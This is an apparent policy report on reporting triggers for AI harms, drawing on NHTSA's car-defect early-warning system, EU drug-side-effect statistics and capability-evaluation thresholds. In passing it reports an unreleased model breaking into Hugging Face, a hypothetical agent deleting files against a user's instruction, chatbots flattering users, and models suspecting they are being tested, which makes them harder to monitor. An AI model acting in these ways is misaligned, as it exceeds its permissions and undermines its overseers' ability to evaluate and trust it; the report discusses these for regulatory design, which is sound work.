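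GM's coding split the evidence of its ignition switch problem among several categories. Two of its employees reported nearly identical faults, one in 2005 and one in 2007. GM filed the first under engine and engine cooling and the second under electrical, even though NHTSA's 2002 rule lists ignition switches as part of the electrical system. It filed a bulletin on the problem under steering. It filed one fatal Cobalt crash as involving none of the coded systems, although the supporting documents included a report in which a Wisconsin state trooper blamed the switch for the failure of the air bags. The trooper had searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about Cobalt ignitions turning off. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the documents in 2007, but neither recorded the trooper's conclusion.

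The early-warning system did raise an alarm, though. In March 2007 an NHTSA analyst flagged a trend of air bags failing to deploy in Cobalts. That September a screener proposed an investigation of Cobalts and Ions, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths. A panel turned the proposal down in November. An air bag investigator had found that the complaint rate was similar to that of comparable cars, and panel members believed the air bags hadn't deployed because the drivers weren't wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. The screener who was supposed to keep watching the issue left in 2008, and nobody took over. Another screener considered reviving the proposal in 2010 but decided against it because the complaint rate was falling.

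In 2011 NHTSA compared 22 vehicles with possible air bag problems. GM's Cobalt ranked 15th for consumer complaints, fourth for deaths and second for injuries. From 2012 GM submitted most of its documents as .docx files, which NHTSA's text filter could not read, and NHTSA staff didn't notice until after the recall. They had looked at only one of 13 later field reports on Cobalt air bags that may have concerned the ignition switch.

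A trigger based on the rate of complaints would probably have missed this defect, since the Cobalt's rate was ordinary in 2007 and falling in 2010. A trigger based on death and injury claims might have caught it. But NHTSA already had a warning from its own analyst, so another report would have helped only if it had made someone find out why the air bags were failing. GM's engineers were better placed to do that than a panel that misunderstood when the air bags were supposed to deploy. A duty on GM to explain the figures might therefore have achieved more than a duty to send them. (The auditors did not examine whether GM had told NHTSA everything it knew.)

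### Honda's missing claims

In October 2014 Honda, which the auditors did not name, told NHTSA that it had failed to report about 1,700 claims of death and injury. Honda gave the exact number as 1,729, covering 2003 to 2014. In January 2015 it agreed to pay $70 million, half for the missing death and injury claims and half for failing to report some warranty claims. The first half comes to about $20,000 per missing claim.

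NHTSA had had reason to be suspicious for years. Its officials told the DOT Office of Inspector General that the manufacturer reported less than comparable companies did. Two NHTSA employees had telephoned the company in late 2011 or early 2012 to ask about inconsistencies, but they never got a full explanation and did not pursue the matter. In another case, NHTSA discovered in 2004 that a large maker of recreational vehicles was not filing required data, including data on deaths and injuries, but did nothing until 2014. The company blamed internal miscommunication and a software failure.

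Both cases support the claim that scheduled returns make under-reporting visible, but they also show that this visibility achieves little without enforcement. Honda's omissions went on for 11 years, and their full number became known only when the company disclosed it.

### The case for the programme

The best evidence in favour of early-warning reporting comes from the Federal Register, where NHTSA reported in 2009 that the data had "assisted or prompted" 80 investigations. These led to 35 recalls covering more than 18 million vehicles, but NHTSA's wording doesn't make clear how many of the investigations it would have opened anyway. The agency opened 1,060 defect investigations of all kinds in the decade to 2015, or about 106 a year. At that rate, early-warning data played some part in roughly one investigation in eight during the programme's first six years.

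NHTSA said in 2009 that the counts and the non-dealer field reports had been the most useful parts. By 2015 its investigative chiefs were telling auditors that the counts were of little use because manufacturers coded them so inconsistently. But NHTSA's staff and the Volpe Center, a research centre within the Transportation Department that carried out an evaluation in 2008, agreed that the non-dealer reports were the most important part of the data, because they can give a specific technical reason to investigate. The evaluation could not establish whether the statistical tests worked. Its scope was limited because of concern about the burden on manufacturers and on NHTSA, and by 2015 nobody outside the agency had reviewed the tests again.

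A small staff partly explains these results. In its reply to the audit, NHTSA pointed out that eight screeners, four early-warning analysts and 16 investigators had handled 1.6 million records over ten years, in a country with 265 million vehicles on the road.

### Objections and reforms

Manufacturers opposed parts of the programme from the start. They told NHTSA in 2002 that consumer complaints were subjective, that the staff who logged them lacked the training to pick the right code, and that one incident could be counted as a complaint, a warranty claim and a lawsuit. Volkswagen worried that NHTSA would draw conclusions from raw numbers without giving manufacturers a chance to rebut them. NHTSA answered that drivers' observations are often the first sign of a defect, and it wrote the definitions so that a claim would not also count as a complaint. It conceded one point to Nissan, which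 feared having to ask every employee whether a friend or neighbour had complained about a car. The final rule covers only complaints that reach the company through its normal channels.

The 2009 rule cut the number of companies that had to file in full. The Federal Register gives the new thresholds:

| Type of vehicle | Yearly production before | Yearly production after |
|---|---|---|
| Cars and other light vehicles, trailers, motorcycles | 500 | 5,000 |
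| Most medium and heavy vehicles | 500 | 5,000 |
| Emergency vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Buses | 500 | 100 |

Raising the reporting threshold let 32 of the 62 light-vehicle manufacturers stop filing quarterly returns. NHTSA lost little useful information, because larger manufacturers had carried out 93% of light-vehicle recalls in the previous five years, and no data from a smaller one had ever prompted an investigation that led to a recall. NHTSA lowered the threshold for buses after considering, among other things, how many people a vehicle carries.

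NHTSA had also proposed adding a code for electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep control in a skid, and requiring manufacturers to identify each model's fuel or propulsion type. Manufacturers of light vehicles objected that changing their data systems and reporting forms would be costly, and NHTSA postponed the changes. It returned to the rule in *Early Warning Reporting, Foreign Defect Reporting* (2012) and added the code in 2013, nearly five years after first proposing it.

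In 2015 NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations, which included working out which test scores are statistically significant, checking how manufacturers assign codes, and having outside experts review the tests. Later that year, Congress raised the maximum penalty for a related series of violations from $35 million to $105 million. In 2023 the Inspector General reported that the defects office had made progress in modernising its data systems but was still missing its own deadlines for investigations. Manufacturers must still file quarterly returns, and NHTSA now separately requires reports of individual crashes that involve automated driving.

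### From cars to AI

An AI regulator would start with the same disadvantage NHTSA had in 1996, because users complain mainly to the developer, if they complain at all. Regular reports from developers to the regulator would help. Developers could list every claim of death or serious injury separately, as car makers do, so that a few grave cases would not be lost in a large total. The Cobalt's rankings in 2011 are a good reason to list these claims separately.

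The counts would be harder to copy for AI. A brake is a physical part that a mechanic can inspect, and cars have had brakes for a century. The categories for AI would have to be kinds of harm or misbehaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or taking actions that a user had forbidden, and people disagree about where these begin and end. GM coded the same fault in different ways even though the rule named the part. AI developers using looser categories would presumably do worse, and a new kind of harm might not get a code for years, as happened with stability control.

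NHTSA also knows how many 2005 Cobalts GM built, and those cars keep the same model and year until they are scrapped. An AI developer can change the model behind a chatbot several times in a quarter without renaming the product, so a quarterly figure could mix a bad version with two good ones. Developers would have to identify each version in their reports and file them more often. The choice of denominator is also less obvious. If people start giving AI agents ten times as many tasks, harm per user could rise steeply while harm per task stays flat. The developer of a model whose weights anyone can download may not know how much people use it.

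AI has no real equivalent of a warranty claim either. NHTSA often found warranty claims more valuable than complaints, because a customer had noticed a problem, a mechanic had carried out a repair and the manufacturer had paid for at least part of it. The payment suggests that the repair was needed. Someone who gets dangerous advice from a free chatbot has nothing to send in for repair, so nobody makes a diagnosis and the company pays nothing.

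Field reports may be the most promising part of the car makers' system to borrow for AI. When a developer investigates why its model misbehaved, its engineers usually write something down, and a rule could require the developer to submit copies. NHTSA had to run a text filter over tens of thousands of car makers' field reports every quarter, but only a few companies develop frontier models, so a small team of officials might be able to read every report in full.

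## How does drug safety monitoring turn reports into warnings?

Drug regulators receive too many reports of suspected side effects to read them all, although a few officials might be able to read every engineer's report on a misbehaving AI model. EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects, run by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), received 1,765,581 reports on about 1.1 million individual cases in 2025, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Regulators therefore use statistics to pick out the combinations of drug and side effect that experts should look at. Whether a company must report a case depends on what happened to the patient, not on these statistics, which are calculated after the reports arrive.

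### The duty to send in a case

The EU's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires companies to report all serious suspected reactions worldwide to EudraVigilance within 15 days of learning of them. Companies have 90 days to report non-serious suspected reactions that occur in the EU. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Companies' reporting of side effects* listed the same deadlines in March 2026.

The US 15-day rule is narrower, because it covers a serious reaction only if it is also unexpected. The eCFR defines "unexpected" as missing from the drug's label, and the label has to match in severity and detail. If it mentions only hepatitis, for example, then the death of liver tissue is unexpected. (The US once required companies to report increases in the frequency of known serious reactions as well, but withdrew that rule.)

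These are event triggers, which means a company sends a separate report within 15 days of learning of each death, however many deaths there are.

### From reports to a ratio

Drug safety monitors usually screen reports for disproportionality, meaning that a harm makes up a larger share of the reports on one drug than of the reports on other drugs. Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports on a new drug, and 20 of them (2%) name hearing loss, compared with 500 (0.5%) of the 100,000 reports on all other drugs.

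| | Hearing loss | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 500 | d = 99,500 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)} = \frac{0.02}{0.005} = 4.$$

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

$$\text{ROR} = \frac{a/b}{c/d} = \frac{ad}{bc} = \frac{20 \times 99{,}500}{980 \times 500} \approx 4.1.$$

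The two results are close because hearing loss is rare in both rows. Chance could still explain part of the difference, so analysts also calculate a 95% confidence interval. For the ROR it is

$$\exp\left(\ln \text{ROR} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{a}+\tfrac{1}{b}+\tfrac{1}{c}+\tfrac{1}{d}}\right),$$

or roughly 2.6 to 6.4. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 20, the smallest number in the table.

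*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review by researchers in Italy and Sweden, gives two customary sets of cut-offs:

- at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-square of at least 4 (chi-square measures how far the counts depart from what one would expect if drug and harm were unrelated);
- at least three reports, or sometimes five, and an interval whose lower end is above 1.

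The new drug easily passes both, with a chi-square of about 41. But a drug with only three reports of hearing loss out of 150 would also pass both, with the same PRR of 4, a chi-square just under 4.1, and an interval whose lower end is about 1.3. These thresholds are low, so a regulator that checks thousands of drugs against thousands of harms will see many pairs pass by chance.

Specialists call a drug-event pair that passes the statistical test a "signal of disproportionate reporting". "Flag" is a safer word for this result, because the pair is not a safety signal until somebody judges that a new causal link, or a change in a known one, is likely enough to be worth checking.

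Bayesian methods add caution when counts are small. They start by assuming that drug and harm are unrelated, and the ratio moves away from 1 only as reports accumulate. One such measure, the information component, is the logarithm of an adjusted ratio of observed to expected reports. A common version adds half a report to each number before dividing. Take a drug with 50 reports, one of which names hearing loss. Its PRR is 4, the same as before, but the expected number is about 0.25, so the adjusted ratio is 1.5 divided by 0.75, or 2. With 20 reports against an expected 5.1, the adjustment only lowers the ratio from 3.9 to 3.6. A flag usually requires the lower end of the information component's interval to be above zero. Another method, the multi-item gamma-Poisson shrinker, uses the whole database to estimate how much to shrink each ratio. Its customary cut-off is a lower bound of at least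 2 on the adjusted ratio's interval.

### From a flag to a warning

After a flag, whoever detected the possible signal checks whether the drug's label already covers the reaction, whether the reports contain enough detail, and whether the patients' cases resemble each other. If the signal passes these checks, an expert from the country leading on that drug decides whether to confirm it. A confirmed signal goes to EMA's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, which can ask the manufacturer for more data. According to EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026), the manufacturer usually gets two months to reply and the committee takes 60 days to assess the answer. The committee may then recommend no further action, a new study, a change to the label, a letter to doctors, an inspection or a formal EU review of the drug.

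EMA gives these figures for 2025:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,765,581 |
| Potential signals that EMA staff reviewed | 1,201 |
| Closed by EMA without validation | 894 |
| Sent by EMA to the committee | 33 |
| Sent by national regulators to the committee | 27 |
| Signals the committee assessed | 60 |
| Label changes recommended by the end of the year | 26 |

The 1,201 potential signals concern only drugs with an EU-wide authorisation, and about a third came from scientific papers and other sources outside the database. The label changes covered side effects ranging from eyelash growth with the cancer drug afatinib to circulatory shock with the antibiotic co-trimoxazole. Another 12 signals led only to routine monitoring, and 21 were still open at the end of the year. The remaining signal, about elderly people who needed hospital treatment after a chikungunya vaccine,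 led to a formal review.

Fewer than 3% of the potential signals that EMA reviewed had reached the committee by the end of the year. Regulators can accept such a low rate from a sensitive first stage because a flag does not automatically lead to a public accusation or a suspended product. A manufacturer normally receives a request for data only after the committee has taken up a signal, so the 894 closed signals placed little burden on companies.

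### When companies had to report the signals

The EU has tried making companies report signals they found in the statistics. In February 2018 it began a pilot in which the makers of selected substances had to monitor EudraVigilance and notify regulators of any signal they had validated. By December 2025 regulators had received 61 notifications. They accepted 13 as valid, and only one was confirmed and reached the committee.

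Industry seems to have disliked the pilot, judging by the Pink Sheet headline *End In Sight For Onerous EU Signal Detection Pilot*. The European Commission abolished the separate notifications in July 2025, and the Dutch medicines regulator, MEB, told companies to handle signals through their internal processes instead. Companies must still monitor the database and describe validated signals in their periodic safety reports. They must also notify regulators in writing of any signal that may be an "emerging safety issue", EMA's category for urgent problems.

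The pilot is probably the closest drug safety has come to a quantitative reporting trigger, although companies had to apply clinical judgement as well as a cut-off. One confirmed signal in almost eight years is a poor result. However, EMA and national regulators were screening the same database throughout, so a company could contribute only by noticing a problem they had missed or noticing it sooner. AI developers often hold data that no regulator has. The pilot is therefore good evidence against having companies repeat a regulator's analysis, but much weaker evidence against requiring them to report what only they can see.

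### Does screening find problems sooner?

EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) describes the main test, which used past data. Researchers took 191 products whose official product information had gained 532 side effects between September 2003 and March 2007, and concentrated on the 405 that appeared on a list of medically important events. They then applied a simple rule to the reports, flagging any pair of product and side effect with at least three reports and a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) whose lower bound was above 1.

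The rule flagged 217 of the 405 side effects (54%) before regulators noticed them by other means, on average 2.45 years earlier. It flagged another 79 later than the usual methods did, and did not flag the remaining 109 during the study period.

In the same period, the rule produced 1,561 flags that would have needed an expert's assessment, or 7.2 for each problem found early. Roughly 14% of the flags were therefore useful, which matches the middle setting in the worked example at the start. By that example's formula, the reviews are worth doing if losing an early detection does at least six times as much harm as a needless review. An extra two years of undetected liver damage would surely do more harm than six needless reviews.

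The result is encouraging, but the study measures only when someone could have started an investigation. A busy assessor in 2004 might have dismissed the flag, as NHTSA's panel did with the Cobalt's air bags. The study's list of true side effects also includes only those that regulators eventually recognised. Side effects that nobody has noticed don't count as misses, so the real sensitivity could be lower. EMA's researchers concluded that screening should supplement older methods, such as reading individual cases and the medical literature.

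The 2024 abstract of *The evolving role of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* calls the method's ability to detect rare and unpredictable reactions in time "unparalleled". The method works much less well for harms that are common even without the drug. When a 60-year-old has a heart attack, few doctors suspect a painkiller, so few send a report. The painkiller rofecoxib turned out to cause heart attacks. According to research cited in the Italian and Swedish review of disproportionality analyses, a network of health records and insurance claims could have revealed the problem about four years before the reports did.

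Depression and suicide are also common among people who don't use chatbots, so statistics on voluntary reports would probably be a weak way to detect a chatbot that made either slightly more likely.

### Choosing the cut-offs

Candore, Juhlin and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases*, tested 15 flagging rules based on five statistics. They ran the rules on seven databases, four of which belonged to drug companies, using 220 products and a reference list of known side effects. The choice of cut-offs made a large difference to a rule's sensitivity and precision, but the choice of statistic made no appreciable difference to the levels a rule could achieve.

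Singh (2016) concluded that suitable cut-offs for the reporting odds ratio (ROR) can approximate all the other methods, so an organisation may as well use whichever is easiest to run and explain. An AI regulator could therefore use a ratio that developers, journalists and legislators can check with a calculator.

A rule becomes stricter if it requires more reports or a higher ratio. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) recommends requiring more reports. Some real side effects raise a patient's risk only modestly, and a rule that requires a high ratio would miss them however many reports came in. Tests on EudraVigilance published in 2013 support this advice. Raising the minimum from three reports to five removed 25% of the false alarms and lost 12% of the true signals that screening had detected early. Raising the required lower bound of the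 PRR reduced sensitivity more.

If the same percentages applied to the 2010 study, requiring five reports would avoid about 340 needless reviews and lose about 26 early detections, or about 13 reviews avoided for each detection lost. That may be a sensible trade for an old drug such as aspirin, but it looks like a bad one for a new drug.

Candore and colleagues found that every method they tested became less precise as a product aged, presumably because regulators find the real problems first while new flags keep arising by chance. EMA suggests that regulators might use different cut-offs as a product gets older.

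Candore and colleagues also found that the rules tended to rank similarly across databases, but how well each performed depended on the database. An AI regulator therefore shouldn't copy "three reports and a ratio of 2" from medicine and expect the same results. It would have to try several cut-offs on its own reports and compare what each one flags with a list of confirmed harms. Medicine can compile that list from decades of product labels, but an AI regulator would have to build its own case by case.

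### Publicity, masking and missing users

Disproportionality measures what people report, and people's reasons for reporting can change while the drug stays the same. Suppose a television programme links the new drug to hearing loss and prompts 20 more patients to report it. The drug now has 40 reports of hearing loss out of 1,020, and its PRR rises from 4 to 7.8. Specialists call this notoriety bias. It is especially troublesome because the extra reports may seem to confirm the original story. If the programme had merely made patients more willing to report every side effect of the drug, the ratio would hardly have changed.

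A heavily reported product can also hide a problem with another one, which specialists call masking. If the example also included an older antibiotic with 20,000 reports, 2,000 of them naming hearing loss, the comparison group would have 2,500 hearing loss reports out of 120,000, or 2.1%. The new drug's PRR would fall from 4 to 0.96 and the flag would disappear, although nothing about the new drug had changed. An analyst can recalculate the ratio without the antibiotic, but only after suspecting that masking has occurred. COVID-19 raised the same concern on a large scale, and a joint group of EMA and national experts has assessed how far reports connected with it masked other signals.

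Analysing patients in separate groups, for example by age or region, has improved both sensitivity and precision in large international databases. But EMA warns that a group can become too uniform. If most of its patients take drugs of the same class, and the whole class damages hearing, no single drug stands out.

The most basic limitation is that nobody knows how many people took the drug. The 20 reports of hearing loss could come from 10,000 patients or 10 million, and the PRR would be 4 in both cases. A drug that caused twice as much of every harm would attract twice as many reports of each, so its ratios would not change. The ratio can even rise when a product improves. If the manufacturer fixed a nausea problem behind 500 of the 1,000 reports, hearing loss would make up 20 of the remaining 500, and its PRR would double to 8.

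A proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 4 does not mean that the drug makes hearing loss four times as likely. Studies comparing these ratios with measured risks have found only weak to moderate correlations, and only for certain kinds of reaction. The review of disproportionality analyses describes an examination of 100 such studies, picked at random, many of which overstated causal links or failed to deal properly with bias. Since even trained pharmacologists make this mistake, an AI regulator that publishes a league table of ratios can expect newspapers to misread them as measures of risk.

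### What would be the drug, and what the side effect?

An AI model is the natural counterpart of a drug's active substance. EMA generally applies a signal to every brand that contains the substance, though sometimes the problem is limited to one strength or one way of taking it. Similarly, a problem in a tutoring app would raise questions about every other app built on the same model, unless the cause was the tutoring company's instructions to the model. Reports would have to identify the underlying model, which the person complaining often doesn't know. The model's version would take the place of the lot number, which has a field in US drug reports.

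AI regulators would also need an agreed list of harms to use in place of side effects. Drug regulators code reactions with a shared medical dictionary, MedDRA. As a rule of thumb, EMA treats two MedDRA terms as synonyms if a person reporting a single case without a specialist's help couldn't be expected to know which one to use. An AI regulator could do the same with, say, "flattered the user" and "reinforced a false belief".

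Finding a comparison group for chatbots is a harder problem. Disproportionality analysis works when the products used for comparison are varied and most of them do not cause the harm. EMA's public database covers 4,525 active substances, whereas reports on chatbots would mostly concern a few products that developers train in similar ways and that may share the same faults.

Suppose chatbots A, B and C account for 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 reports in a year, and 5% of the reports on each concern emotional dependence. Every PRR is 1, even if 5% is far too many. Now an update doubles A's share to 10%. A's PRR rises to 2, which is just enough for a flag, and B's falls to 0.54 although B hasn't changed. If B's share then doubles as well, A's ratio drops to 1.14 and B's recovers only to 1.08. Two of the three chatbots have got worse, and neither has a ratio anywhere near 2. (The rule based on the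 lower bound would only just flag A and would miss B.)

Competing developers often adopt the same techniques at about the same time, so a method that only identifies outliers cannot detect a harm they all introduce together.

Frequent updates also make harms harder to detect. Suppose a model version receives 150 reports before it is replaced, and each report has a 2% chance of naming a particular harm, four times the normal 0.5%. On average, three reports would name the harm, which is the minimum for a flag. But about 42% of the time, two or fewer would, and the version would be replaced without a flag. Combining reports on several versions gives larger numbers but dilutes a fault that only one of them has. In the EudraVigilance study, screening detected problems an average of 2.45 years earlier for drugs that stayed on the market. Many AI models are replaced sooner than that, so a warning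 has to arrive within weeks to be of much use, unless the next model inherits the fault.

A regulator could shorten the delay between a report and a flag by calculating the ratios more often, but this wouldn't produce any more reports. Researchers have mostly tested monthly screening for drugs, and regulators have screened more frequently during intensive vaccination campaigns.

AI has one big advantage in checking a flag. The eCFR requires drug reports to include whether the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether it came back when the patient resumed. An AI developer can run a much better version of this test by giving the same conversation to the old model and the new one a few hundred times each and counting how often the fault appears in each. This won't settle whether months of talking to a chatbot harmed somebody. For many faults, though, it could give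 an answer in days, while EMA's committee process usually takes about four months once the committee requests data.

Some reports are worth investigating without first calculating a ratio. EMA's guideline recommends a short list of "designated medical events", which are events known to be caused by drugs in most cases, and assessors look at these whatever the statistics show. An AI regulator could keep a similar list. If an agent deletes a company's files after its user has told it not to, there is little doubt about the cause, and the regulator doesn't need to wait for two more reports.

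## Should a capability evaluation score trigger a report?

A capability score can rise before a model is released, whereas complaints about cars and reports of drug side effects arrive after something has gone wrong. Developers already run the tests, so reporting the results would take little extra work.

OpenAI's Astra model shows how early a warning can come. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported that on 7 August 2026, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached a critical level of hacking ability, and slowed work on it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI still called the evidence preliminary. By 1 September, after more tests, it was convinced that Astra had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can,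 with suitable tools and access, discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human guidance. A government would presumably want to hear about such a model before its release, and a rule triggered only by an injury can't ensure that it does.

The best counter-example is from a few weeks earlier. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company wasn't monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face in July, because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). If the company's tests led to that underestimate, a trigger based on the same tests wouldn't have fired.

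### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Most leading developers have published a policy on which capabilities would make a model too dangerous without extra protection. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contained capability thresholds, and most described them in words. Anthropic's first threshold for weapons, for example, was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology was meaningful help to a novice beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds to stay flexible while the science was young. Only xAI and Magic, a small coding company, relied heavily on benchmark numbers, and xAI's policy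 described its thresholds as ones the company "may utilize".

Crossing one of these thresholds mainly obliges the company itself to act, such as by protecting the model's weights better or delaying a release. METR lists nine elements that recur across the policies, and a promise to notify a government is not among them, so whether an official hears about a crossed threshold depends on the company.

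The companies can also change their thresholds. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. That reason is sensible, but if a law required a report whenever a model crossed the developer's own threshold, a rewrite would also change the legal duty. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, but lets them choose the thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice is stricter, requiring its signatories to define measurable risk tiers for each major risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

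The US government has a framework for evaluating advanced models. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described the plan as voluntary, with reviews before release. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced the framework in August but is not publishing it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether it contains a numerical threshold.

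The capability clauses of H.R. 9477, the U.S. House of Representatives bill on AI incidents, also set their threshold in words, such as "materially enable or accelerate". A developer must report within seven days of when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that it has something to report. If the bill had been law and had covered Astra, OpenAI's deadline would have depended on what counts as a reasonable belief. It would have been 14 August if "cannot rule out" is enough, and 8 September if only the firmer conclusion is. A numerical threshold could remove that ambiguity, but it would create some others.

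### A score with a margin of error

Suppose a regulator has 100 hacking tasks and wants a report on any model that can do at least 50% of tasks like these. A new model passes 46. With a different 100 tasks of the same kind it might have passed 41 or 52, so the score is only an estimate of the model's true pass rate. For a score $\hat p$ on $n$ tasks, a common formula for the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

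With $\hat p = 0.46$ and $n = 100$, the interval runs from about 37% to 56%. Whether the developer has to report depends on which of these figures the regulator compares with the 50% line:

| A report is due when | Passes needed out of 100 | Report at 46? | Chance of a report if the true rate is 50% | Chance if it is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the upper end of the interval is above 50% | 41 | Yes | 97% | 46% |
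| the score itself is at least 50% | 50 | No | 54% | 3% |
| the lower end of the interval is above 50% | 60 | No | 3% | almost none |

A rule that specifies only "50%" applies to the measured score, and it would miss nearly half of the models whose true score is exactly 50%. A rule that requires a report when the upper end of the confidence interval reaches 50% would catch almost all of them, but it would also produce many needless reports on models whose true score is 40%. Because a report should require less evidence than a withdrawal, the upper end of the interval suits a duty to report and the lower end suits a duty to withdraw a model. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" wording follows the same logic as the upper-end rule.

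The choice of rule also affects how thoroughly a developer will want to test. With 20 tasks, the upper-end rule requires a report at 6 or more passes (30%), and the lower-end rule at 15 or more (75%). A developer that wants to avoid reporting would therefore prefer a long test under the upper-end rule and a short one under the lower-end rule. With 1,000 tasks, the rules would require a report at about 47% and 53% respectively, so the choice would hardly matter.

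### Different set-ups, different scores

The confidence interval accounts only for chance in which tasks are in the test. How a developer runs the test can change the score by much more than the interval's width.

A model that succeeds at each task 20% of the time will score about 20% if the tester gives it one attempt per task. If the tester allows ten independent attempts and counts a task as passed when any of them works, the expected score is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. Both figures are valid, but the higher one is probably more relevant to hacking, since an attacker can usually tell when a break-in has worked and can keep trying until then. It is less relevant to growing a virus, where each attempt may take weeks and a novice may not recognise a failure.

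The score also depends on the tools a model is given. Testers usually put the model inside a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands, search the web or work in several steps. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that scaffolding was a key factor in advancing capabilities, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. A model also tends to do better with more computing per task, because it can check its work and try another approach. METR keeps some of these conditions constant in its tests. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR ran each model about eight times on each task, mostly with one standard scaffold, but altered the scaffold slightly for two OpenAI models.

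A rule based on a score would therefore have to fix several things before anyone runs the test:

- the tasks, and who keeps them secret so that they don't end up in training data;
- the scaffold and tools;
- the number of attempts, and how to combine them into one score;
- the limit on time, money or computing for each task;
- whether the developer must switch off its safety filters;
- the stage of development at which the test is due;
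- which end of the interval counts.

The more exactly the regulator fixes the test set-up, the better it can compare companies, but the sooner the test falls behind what people can do with a model. A hacker in 2027, for example, won't use a scaffold from 2025. One remedy is to require two results, one from the standard set-up and one from the developer's best set-up, and to base the trigger on the higher score. In seven of the twelve policies that METR compared, the company already said it would try to bring out a model's full capabilities in testing.

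UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models often suspect they are being tested, so even a well-specified test may not show how a model will behave in ordinary use.

### Tests that wear out

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to put capability on a single scale. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed a given share of the time. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. METR finds the figure by fitting a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the time a human expert takes.

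The horizon has grown very fast. In March 2025 METR put the doubling time at about seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put it at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), and the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that pace horizons grow tenfold in a year. H.R. 9477 gives the Commerce Department 180 days to set its thresholds, and in that time the leading horizon would roughly triple. On the current trend, a public model would cross a 100-hour threshold in about seven months.

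The tests are also running out of hard tasks, which researchers call saturation. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR added longer ones in January 2026, but its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers that winter, already described the larger set as "nearly saturated". When a model passes nearly every task, its score is a poor guide to how much harder a task it could complete. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. At the current rate of doubling, moving from the low end to the high end would take about 13 months. A reporting threshold of 24 hours would fall inside the interval, so whether the developer had to report would again depend on which end the regulator chose.

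Harder tests are expensive. Two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. This is probably why testers so often estimate how long tasks take people instead of measuring it. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured human times.

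Some abilities are also hard to score this way. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A score on checkable tasks can therefore rise sharply while an equally important ability barely changes.

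One clause of H.R. 9477 covers models that can speed up AI research, and evidence of that is even harder to reduce to a number. METR had privileged access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there, according to Newsroom America. But much of the evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and METR and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. This is a fair argument for confidential reports to a government, which could see the redacted evidence. H.R. 9477 would exempt such reports from public-records laws.

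### A fixed line or a jump?

A regulator could require a report whenever a score has risen by a set amount since the developer's last report. With a fixed threshold, the regulator learns that a model has a particular ability. But once all the leading models have passed that threshold, nearly every new model will pass it too, and the regulator will learn little from the reports. A trigger based on score increases continues to work as models improve, so the regulator wouldn't have to keep changing the threshold.

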